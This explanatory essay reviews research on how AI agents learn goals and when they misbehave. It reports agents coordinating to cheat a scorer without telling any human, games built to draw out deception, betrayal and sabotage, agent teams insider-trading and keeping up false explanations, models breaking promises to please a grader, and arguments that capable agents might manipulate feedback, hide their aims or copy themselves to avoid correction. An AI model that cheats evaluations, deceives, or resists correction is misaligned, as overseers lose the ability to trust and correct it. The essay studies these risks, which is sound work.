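A few agents behaved better. Some read the messages, judged the attack unethical and left. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the group for consent. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. But no agent tried to tell a human what was happening, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it.

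It is hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined may therefore have been unusually ready to be persuaded. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents would see a cheat. The experiments show that a peer's example can greatly increase cheating, but not how large this effect was in the attack.

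The agents also helped one another when they gained nothing from it. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the group information about the scorer. One of these agents still had a very large computing budget and hesitated because the experiment would end its run, but it agreed after others urged it to go ahead.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose, so their apparent self-sacrifice may not show a real concern for others. Some had almost used up their budgets, and others thought the scorer would fail them anyway. The one with the large budget reasoned its prospects might already be close to zero. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt when it decided the risk to its task was too great. OpenAI had also trained models to work with other agents on shared tasks, so the volunteers' helpfulness may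 have been a habit from that training.

OpenAI found direct signs that training contributed to the attack. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and training reinforced this. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common, and OpenAI believes this grew out of training them to work together. The test conditions also mattered. Many tasks had no known solution, some agents could keep working for days, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

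### Games designed to bring out bad behaviour

Researchers can also deliberately change a situation to see how agents respond. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and builds games in which that behaviour might be useful. The system selects existing games or invents new ones, then changes the rules, the other players or the instructions. To encourage betrayal, for example, it might add a partner that believes the player's promises. It also tries to discard games that a player could win just as well by ordinary good play.

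Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played 204 of these scenarios three times each, with instructions to play to win. Another model judged whether they had attempted the behaviour. For 60 scenarios, Gu and colleagues could also compare the altered game with a version that lacked the change:

| Behaviour | Share of games with an attempt | Increase over the unaltered game, in percentage points |
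|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | 14.7 |
| Deception | 54.8% | 5.9 |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | 9.4 |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | 16.0 |
| Exploiting a loophole | 30.3% | 20.0 |
| Secret coordination | 13.3% | −0.2 |

The attempt rates do not show how often these models would betray or sabotage anyone in ordinary work, because the designers built the games to make such acts tempting. The increases are better evidence of the setting's effect. They averaged 10.9 points across the six behaviours, but only those for sabotage and exploiting loopholes were clearly greater than zero, and the loophole result comes from just seven scenarios. In one game where players contributed to a shared fund, Gu and colleagues made the other players give more after the model had twice contributed generously. With this change, the model tried to give a false impression of its intentions in 8 out of 12 games, up from 2 out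 of 12.

Some of the rates may also be misleading. Human reviewers found that models sometimes misunderstood the rules, and that the target behaviour was not always clearly distinct from normal play. Gu and colleagues left out Claude models, which refused to play, so the averages describe only the models that took part.

### Training and circumstances

The same model can cheat more or less often depending on its situation. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, put seven open models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and gave them inside information about a coming merger, without instructing them to use it. A single agent traded on the information in 35.4% of runs. When three copies of the model split the work of gathering information, recommending a trade and deciding, they did so in 68.2%. The groups also kept up a false explanation under questioning in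 62.2% of all runs, compared with 31.0% for single agents.

The models had not changed, so the difference came from the team arrangement. In a team, the agent that made the trade not only worked with others but also received a recommendation from one of them, which may have made the decision seem less like its own.

Onyame and colleagues then kept the situation the same but trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. The teams' rate of improper trading fell from 68% to 37%. The models were older and weaker than those in Vaid's experiments, but the result shows that training can make agents less likely to engage in misconduct when the situation encourages it.

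Training can also encourage misconduct. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

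## How can one tell what goal an agent has learned?

Developers can retrain a model when they catch it lying or cheating. An agent that behaves well is harder to interpret, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation in training. The difference appears only when the agent faces a new situation, so researchers have deliberately created such situations to look for it.

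### Two goals that fit the same choices

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a traveller choose from lists of them. It scores each flight on price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that give the traveller's choice the highest score on every list. The traveller's real weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2, as if the traveller liked expensive night flights.

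Suppose the assistant learns from the first two lists in this table and must then choose from the third:

| List | Price | Stops | Night flight? | Score by the real weights | Score by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (traveller's choice) | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second (traveller's choice) | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
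| Second | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

On the first two lists, the traveller took the only non-stop flight, and both sets of weights fit that choice. The new list has two non-stop flights, and the assistant books the one the traveller would like less. Thousands more lists like the first two would not have corrected this mistake, but seeing the traveller choose once between two non-stop flights could have.

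In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In reward hacking, by contrast, the reward itself reinforces the wrong behaviour. The assistant's feedback was correct, but it didn't show which of several goals was right.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the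 level.

The agent did pick up many coins on the way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper adds that this small difference may come only from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost as well as before, so it was probably bumping into coins by accident. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, which suggests that the coin had a slight influence.

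The training levels varied widely in layout, so the agent learned to handle obstacles it had never seen. But only changing the coin's position could distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level and got good results with the coin in all positions.

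When two goals both fit the training, the agent's own biases determine which one it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive which goal carries over.

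An agent can also keep pursuing something that was only a means to reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

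Shah and colleagues found a similar error, which arose from the agent's own success. Their agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have collected apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had already played without monsters present, and they switched to apples.

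Language models can make the same mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues, in each of which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still replied, "What's 6?"

### Following an expert

Some agents can learn from others, as people do. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to pick up information from another player during a game and remember it. The training used no recordings of people, but the agents could imitate a person in settings they had never seen.

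In one task, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. With five spheres there could be 120 orders, so an agent searching alone is likely to lose reward on wrong guesses. In some training games, an expert player visited the spheres in the correct order and then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to repeat the route from memory afterwards. It received no reward for following the expert, but it was also trained to predict the expert's position, which probably helped.

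Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, losing reward repeatedly and doing far worse than a random policy. Its observations included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and lost much less reward. The agent did much worse with the bad guide because it was still skilled at following.

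In training, the other player had always been right, so the agent would have behaved the same way whether its goal was to follow that player or to find the correct order using that player as evidence. Only the second goal would give it a reason to stop following when the other player was wrong. The agent learned to copy, but not that copying worked because the other player was right.

Something similar could happen to an agent that learned how to behave from a decent society. It might come to value honesty, or it might learn to act like those around it, and nobody could tell which while everyone around it was honest. The difference would show among liars, where an agent that had learned to fit in would start to lie. In Vaid's experiments, language models that rarely cheated alone copied a teammate's cheat, which suggests that good conduct can depend heavily on how others behave.

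The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to follow selectively. This resembles moving the coin in a few levels. Training could favour the ability to tell good guides from bad only if the agent met bad guides and earned less reward by copying them.

An agent that keeps learning can also correct a wrong goal, provided that its mistakes are reversible. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a forest where trees grew back more slowly as their number fell. While the agent was clumsy, cutting more trees was always better, so nothing distinguished the goal "cut as many trees as possible" from "cut trees sustainably". Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost nothing for a long time, then learned to leave enough trees standing. In a version where a bare forest never grew back, the agent destroyed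 the forest permanently.

### The grader and the user

A language model can understand that an automated process, called a grader, is scoring its work, and it can learn to aim for a high score. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that tries to score well will give the same answers as one that tries to be helpful. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these two goals apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

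Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then face the same task, which they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that serves its developers would break the promise more often when the developers want the task finished, while a model that serves the grader would break it more often when the grader does. The researchers used training to convey these preferences because a model might not believe them if they were stated in the prompt, or might recognise a test.

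They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The later version depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted:

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference in percentage points |
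|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the copies' rates of promise-breaking is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as whether programs should use double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so training had not just made them more responsive to any document. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training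 that taught the model to cheat on tests.

The effect may not be general. A course project reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This suggests that the amount or kind of reinforcement learning matters, though one negative result does not undermine the findings on o3.

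### How a strategy spreads during training

More training might favour agents that try to satisfy the grader, much as natural selection favours some traits in a population of animals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a forum post based on a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

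A simple formula is enough to follow the reasoning. Suppose each batch of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a factor that depends on how much better it scores than the alternatives. Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into addition:

L(t) = L(0) + k × g × t

Here L is the natural logarithm of the odds, t is the number of batches, g is the behaviour's advantage in reward, and k measures how strongly training responds to that advantage. The earlier calculation about cheating on hard problems followed this rule. A cheating attempt was 20 times as likely to pass as an honest one, so each round multiplied the odds of cheating by 20.

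A rule of this kind comes from population genetics, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested it on language models. The report fitted the learning constant to a single run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. It could also predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning.

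Starting out rare delays a behaviour less than one might expect. If k × g is 0.01, a behaviour that starts in 1 in 1,000 attempts takes about 690 batches to appear in half of all attempts. One that starts in 1 in 10,000 takes about 920.

The variety of training environments affects whether an agent learns a trick that works in only one of them or the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. For example, the trick might start at odds of 1 to 10 against an ordinary attempt, and the general strategy at 1 to 10,000. If each batch in which a strategy is useful adds 0.01 to its log-odds, then 1,000 batches from the trick's environment multiply both odds by about 22,000, and the trick remains 1,000 times as common as the general strategy.

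If the same 1,000 batches are split equally among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 100 of them, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7, to 0.27. The general strategy benefits from all 1,000 batches, so its odds reach 2.2, and it becomes eight times as common as each local trick. In the *Physics of RL* model, enough variety also lets reward-seeking dominate, even if it starts out very unlikely.

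But wanting to help the user is also a general strategy, so in this calculation variety would favour it over local tricks just as much. Reward-seeking has an advantage over helpfulness only where the grader rewards something that users do not want. Suppose this happens in 5% of tasks and the advantage there is again 0.01 per batch. The odds of reward-seeking relative to helpfulness then grow by a factor of only 1.6 after 1,000 batches, but by about 150 after 10,000. With a grader that never made mistakes, the formula would give reward-seeking no advantage, and the odds would stay at their starting value.

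This also explains why varied training corrected the coin agent's goal but may not correct a reward-seeker's. Moving the coin creates levels where going right earns no reward. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, and acts on that prediction, scores well on new programming tasks too, however many are added. Højmark and colleagues warn that widening the range of training tasks may therefore fail to remove reward-seeking. In XLand, too, variety worked against attachments to particular objects but strengthened general habits that helped in most games.

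A trait can even spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simulations, the researchers kept the reward rule fixed and varied how closely a trait was correlated with good actions. Traits that tended to occur with good actions became more common, and those that occurred with bad actions became rarer. A trait's spread during training is therefore weak evidence that the trait itself was rewarded, and even weaker evidence that the agent values it.

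### How much a test can settle

A test can distinguish only between goals that its designers thought to compare. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not seeking the coin, but the agent might have been heading to the right or to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent kept running to the right all 114 times it reached the wall.

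With language models, more goals could explain the same behavior. Højmark and colleagues say their method does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding being changed by further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. These differences would matter most when no grader was evaluating the model, because a model that sought approval only as a means to something else would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

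A model's goal may also depend on the setting. It might try to please people in ordinary conversation but think about graders when given a programming task like those in its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation.

Models that recognise a test can distort the result. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preference. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect such models to behave better when tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests retained some value.

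Bad behaviour in a new situation does not identify its cause. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to give informative answers to harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded harmful answers directly, in which case the model learned what it was rewarded for. Telling the two apart requires training records, which outsiders seldom have.

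These experiments also do not show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, though the agent that followed a bad guide came from research with a different purpose.

### Is "goal" the right word?

A policy can act as if it had a goal without representing one. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if it does some task well, whether or not it represents the goal or desires it. They also require that the agent could do the intended task after a little further training. By this definition, the coin agent had the goal of reaching the end of the level, though a rule such as "keep going right and avoid obstacles" would explain nearly everything it did.

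The coin agent was trained with two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. They learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent contains no single clear goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. But the actor ran straight through the wall when it could.

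Langosco and colleagues propose a way to decide when it is justified to describe an agent as having a goal. They compare how well two assumptions predict the agent's path: that it is trying to reach some place, or that it follows a fixed rule for what to do at each position. In a small grid, they gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to the goal's old location. The probability was only 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each one is, which makes it impractical in complicated worlds.

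The follower adapted its route to wherever the other player went, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of movements. But it could have been following a simple rule of steering towards a visible player. Hiding the other player behind a door that the follower could open, like the food in the bat game, would help show whether it sought that player's company or guidance.

The later version of o3 comes closer to having a goal in the ordinary sense. The two copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had learned from the documents about the grader and OpenAI's leadership, yet one usually broke its promise and the other usually kept it. A fixed habit of breaking promises could not produce that difference. The model was using its beliefs to work out which action would score well, and it often spelled out the choice in its written reasoning.

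## Would a learner with a human-like life come to share human values?

None of the agents in these experiments had a childhood, a family or a society like those in which people grow up. Someone who thinks that an AI could learn human values by living as people do can therefore accept all the results so far and still argue as follows:

1. People acquire their values mostly by learning during their lives.
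2. The learning process and the social world do most of the work, and innate rewards do little.
3. An AI could have a similar learning process and live in a similar world.
4. It would therefore acquire similar values.

The argument concerns an AI that learns the way a person does, in a person's surroundings, but whose built-in rewards may be different. It works only if different rewards would still lead to much the same values. Its best defences come from researchers who accept only parts of it.

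### Values learned within a lifetime

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI safety researchers, argue in detail that people learn their values. Their 2022 "shard theory" starts from a limit on what genes can do. Genes can attach a circuit to a sense organ, because the nerves from the eyes or the tongue run to predictable places in the brain. But each person has to learn ideas such as death, family or high status, and genes cannot specify in advance where in the brain such an idea will end up or what pattern of activity will represent it. Turner infers that no innate circuit can detect and reward a person's thought of helping a friend.

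People blind from birth have a quite different layout of brain functions from sighted people. Even if ideas such as that of a person usually form in the same part of the brain, a circuit that detected them by location would fail in people blind from birth. If caring about others depended on that circuit, they would lack something important that sighted people have, which Turner does not believe.

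Genes can supply crude rewards, however, and learning can build on them. Suppose a hungry baby finds sugar rewarding. If the baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and drink, it becomes more likely to reach for the next pouch it sees. Once it can remember that there is juice behind it, it also learns to turn around, because that leads to the same reward. Pope and Turner call the resulting set of influences on the baby's decisions a shard, which is most active in situations like those in which it formed.

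*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a researcher, explains friendship in the same way. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes the theory as focusing on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Pope and Turner point out that human development is the only process we know of that reliably produces agents who care about things in the real world and, at least sometimes, about one another.

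Learned values can even override innate rewards. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although their brains would reward them for taking it, and some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. This example comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future AI with brain-like learning safe.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker object that the mind comes with many specialised abilities built in. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes reviews this dispute and sides with those who think the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns from scratch. Many researchers who build neural-network models of the brain would agree.

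*The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, raises another objection, from behaviour genetics. Genes account for about half of the differences between people in personality traits, and political attitudes are partly heritable too. But no gene can contain an opinion about a modern political party, so genes may instead affect how easily someone feels fear or how much they enjoy company, and experience may turn these tendencies into political opinions. Heritability also measures differences between people, so it does little to explain why nearly everyone cares about their friends.

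Turner first put the chance that innate circuits can reach several interesting learned ideas below 4%, but raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to make particular knowledge collect in a chosen part of an artificial network. The theory may also be too simple. *Shard Theory*, a forum post that compares it with findings from psychology and neuroscience, notes that it resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on what people come to value. When a reader asked how the theory explains romantic jealousy, a defender did not know and could only suggest imitation and past experiences of being left alone.

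These objections allow for a good deal of innate structure, but they do not undermine the claim that people learn most of their particular values.

### Small rewards with large effects

The argument also depends on innate rewards playing only a small role in shaping human values, which could mean either that the rewards are simple or that they make little difference. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If that is roughly right, learning supplies nearly all the detail in a person's values.

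Simple rewards can still greatly change what an agent learns to do. Byrnes gives the example of an agent like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games. If it gets 1 point for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes very good at winning, but if the two numbers are swapped, the same program becomes very good at losing. Both versions would learn almost everything they knew from experience, but they would use it for opposite goals.

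Innate rewards are essential to Turner and Pope's own theory. They suggest that adults may come to care about children because an innate circuit makes a child's smile rewarding. One reader objected that an adult who understood that a child was drowning would surely care without any such circuit. That may be true of an adult who already cares about people for other reasons, but it doesn't explain how a learner with no social rewards would come to care about anyone.

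Byrnes argues that a human-like life would not lead a learner to share human values. In Byrnes's account, the cortex learns, but rewards from the hypothalamus and brainstem, deeper parts of the brain, steer it. Even the desire for friendship or justice ultimately comes from these rewards. An AI that learned in the same way but had a different reward function could therefore understand people well and still not care whether they lived or died.

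Byrnes supports this partly with evidence from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. He also argues, more philosophically, that a cortex that only predicts sensory input can learn how the world is, but not how it ought to be. He gives the example of MuZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing programs, which would act at random forever if every reward were zero.

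The MuZero example shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that the reward must be social. A child rewarded only for food and warmth might still become attached to the parents who provide them. Byrnes answers that an agent that gains by cooperating in 95% of situations will not necessarily cooperate in the other 5%. If it keeps learning, it can discover which situations those are.

Some evidence from people and animals suggests that both innate drives and experience matter. Some people who affectionately raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth were still severely injured by them. Byrnes also cites attempts to teach empathy to people who lacked it, which seem to have taught some of them to fake it better. On the other hand, children who were extremely neglected in Romanian orphanages show how badly development can go without a normal upbringing. None of these cases is a controlled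 experiment, and a wolf differs from a child in much more than its social drives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that children evolved to respond well to loving parents, so programmers who wanted an AI to become kind when people treated it kindly would have to build in that response. He thinks this would be harder than making the AI kind regardless of how it was treated.

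### Absorbing a culture

A reader of Byrnes's work proposed that people might absorb values from those around them without needing a reward. The reader drew on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people acquire many of their mental tools from their culture. Infants usually learn by 8 to 12 months that an object still exists when they can't see it. The reader suggested that infants absorb this from living among adults who take it for granted, and that children might absorb kindness in the same way.

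Byrnes doubts the example, because a study found that chicks that have never met another animal still behave as if hidden objects continue to exist. Kindness also differs from a belief about objects. There is no culture where people are kind and honest simply because it has never occurred to them to be anything else, so a person who knows how to lie still needs a reason not to. Byrnes thinks that people imitate others because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, but avoid it if someone they despise does. The reader largely conceded the point, but still thought that culture might shape people's social drives early in life.

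Another version of this view gives language the main role. Innate drives provide a starting point, and people then learn more abstract values through the associations between words. This would help explain how someone can care about justice for people they will never meet. It also gives culture a large role, though the drives are still necessary.

Culture determines much of what people value, since people who grow up in different religions often disagree about how to live. But a learner can know a norm without wanting to keep it. The artificial agents that inferred norms from watching others kept them because their designers had built them to comply, and the agent with the bad guide had learned to follow its guide but not when to stop.

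The idea of absorbing values fits language models better than it fits people, because the models pick up human ways of talking and reasoning from text without first having to admire anyone. Byrnes accepts that this can make them behave decently. But they learn from a record of human life, so their behavior does not support the claim that living such a life would be enough by itself. Byrnes expects language models to behave worse as reinforcement learning shapes more of what they do. The changes in o3 during training are consistent with this, although they come from a single run without safety training.

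### Giving an AI a life

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes agents that would live more like people than chatbots do. They would learn continuously for years, acting in the world through computers and instruments and using their own predictions to plan. People could still be an important part of their lives. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that its experience includes people.

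These agents would also learn from different rewards. Developers often train language models by asking people to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this prevents an AI from discovering good ideas that the judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happens. Someone who has baked a cake from an AI's recipe, for example, can report how it tasted.

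To keep such an agent useful, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that users can adjust. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a single reward. The user would also say how satisfied they were. The system would use these answers to improve how it combined the measurements, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

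Silver and Sutton rely on users to keep correcting an agent's reward, and they do not claim that the agent would come to share human values merely by living among people. Their proposal therefore supports the idea that an AI could have a rich life of its own, but not the idea that its rewards would hardly matter.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) doubts that an artificial agent could even have a life similar enough to a human's. Minai argues that an agent's values depend on its body, its drives and what it can do in its surroundings. An artificial agent might have no family ties, might not expect to age as animals do, and might be able to copy its own mind. People can guess why a bird flies away from them because they also avoid danger, but they may share much less with an AI.

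Byrnes thinks a body matters less for intelligence. The Irish author and poet Christopher Nolan won acclaim although he had quadriplegia all his life, and programmers could give an AI a virtual body if it needed one. But Nolan had a human brain with human drives and grew up among people, so his example does not show that an AI without those drives would acquire similar values.

Despite these doubts, Minai wants to raise AI in a more human way. Developers usually train a very capable model and then teach it how to behave, which Minai compares to civilising an adult who grew up among wolves. Minai would instead give agents innate traits that make them easier to teach, and train their values and abilities together, in stages. The aim would be "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all of the time, which is all people expect of well-behaved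 humans and trained animals.

Tice and colleagues' experiments give some support to teaching values early, since the text about AI that their models were first trained on still affected them after later training. But those models learned from text, and Minai reports no test of an agent that learned its values in stages from its own experience.

### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes shares Silver and Sutton's expectation that agents learning mainly from experience will become extremely capable, but replied in 2025 that their plan for controlling such agents would fail. Suppose that an AI fitness coach could choose between two plans:

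| Plan | Steps per day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly advice | 7,000 | 7 | 68 |
| Threats and constant supervision | 12,000 | 8 | 62 |

If the reward is a weighted sum that favours more steps, more sleep and a lower heart rate, the threatening plan gets a higher reward whatever the weights are. Adjusting the weights cannot fix this, because none of the measurements shows whether the user is being bullied. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward might help, but a frightened user may report being delighted. Byrnes warns that a powerful agent could force or manipulate people into giving it better feedback.

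Byrnes compares the adjustable reward function to a hundred-dimensional snake pit. If every reward function available to the system would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them does not help.

This objection depends on how limited the choice is, and Byrnes is unsure exactly what Silver and Sutton have in mind. Their network could also take the user's conversations with the agent as input, so it might learn to penalise threats. But the network would then be scoring the agent's conduct, and the agent could learn to deceive it, which was also a risk with the model that scored SIMA 2.

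Silver and Sutton expect feedback to reveal such faults so that the system can correct them. Byrnes agrees that this works with current agents. When an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points, for example, its designers could change the reward and retrain it. The method fails once an agent can foresee the correction and has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by hiding its aims or copying itself to another computer.

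Designers could make such plans less attractive by rewarding the agent only for what happens over the next hour. The agent would then have less reason to seek lasting power, but it would also be less able to carry out the long-term projects that Silver and Sutton want such agents for. Byrnes therefore disagrees with them mostly about whether people will still be able to correct an agent once it is much more capable than they are. The forest agent that cut down too many trees eventually learned not to, but only in the version where the trees could grow back.

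### Building in social drives

Byrnes thinks the problem could be solved, because some people are both very capable and kind, and some combination of innate rewards and experience must have made them so. Byrnes proposes to work out how human social drives function, improve them where possible, and build them into an AI that also has suitable experiences.

Two drives matter most in this plan. One, which Byrnes calls "Sympathy Reward", makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. The other, "Approval Reward", makes it pleasant when other people think well of you. It can also work when nobody is watching, because people imagine how someone they admire would see them. Byrnes thinks this is how pride, honesty and respect for norms develop.

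Nobody yet knows how these drives work in the brain. Byrnes sketched a possible mechanism in 2024, but it still needs experimental evidence. Programmers would also face the difficulty that Turner described for genes. To reward sympathy, an AI's reward function has to detect when the AI is thinking about a happy person, even though the AI forms its ideas about people and happiness only as it learns.

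The drives might also attach to the wrong things. People seem to recognise one another partly through innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving, but many also feel something for animals and teddy bears, and people sometimes feel nothing for other humans. An AI might sympathise with other AIs, especially if it spent most of its time with them. Byrnes suggests tuning the AI's responses to human faces and speech, but a robot can also have a human-like face and voice.

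Either drive could be dangerous on its own. An AI that cared only about making people feel good might keep everyone on drugs, and one that cared only about approval might manipulate people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes a mixture would avoid both outcomes but does not know the right mixture.

Human social drives also include spite and the desire for status. Byrnes thinks compassion and pleasure in others' misfortune come from separate circuits, so programmers could strengthen compassion and remove the other. Status-seeking looks harder to remove because, in Byrnes's account, it comes from the same desire for approval that leads people to follow norms and take pride in being honest.

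People may also behave well partly because others might catch them if they did not, and a very powerful AI would have less to fear from being caught. Byrnes concludes, in a 2026 dialogue that presents both sides of this question, that pride in one's own virtues can survive great differences in power, but only under the right conditions. A learner may not acquire that pride, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes therefore does not want an AI's honesty to depend mainly on winning approval from particular people. It might instead grow from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which could lead the AI to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Byrnes prefers this plan to the alternatives but expects it to fail.

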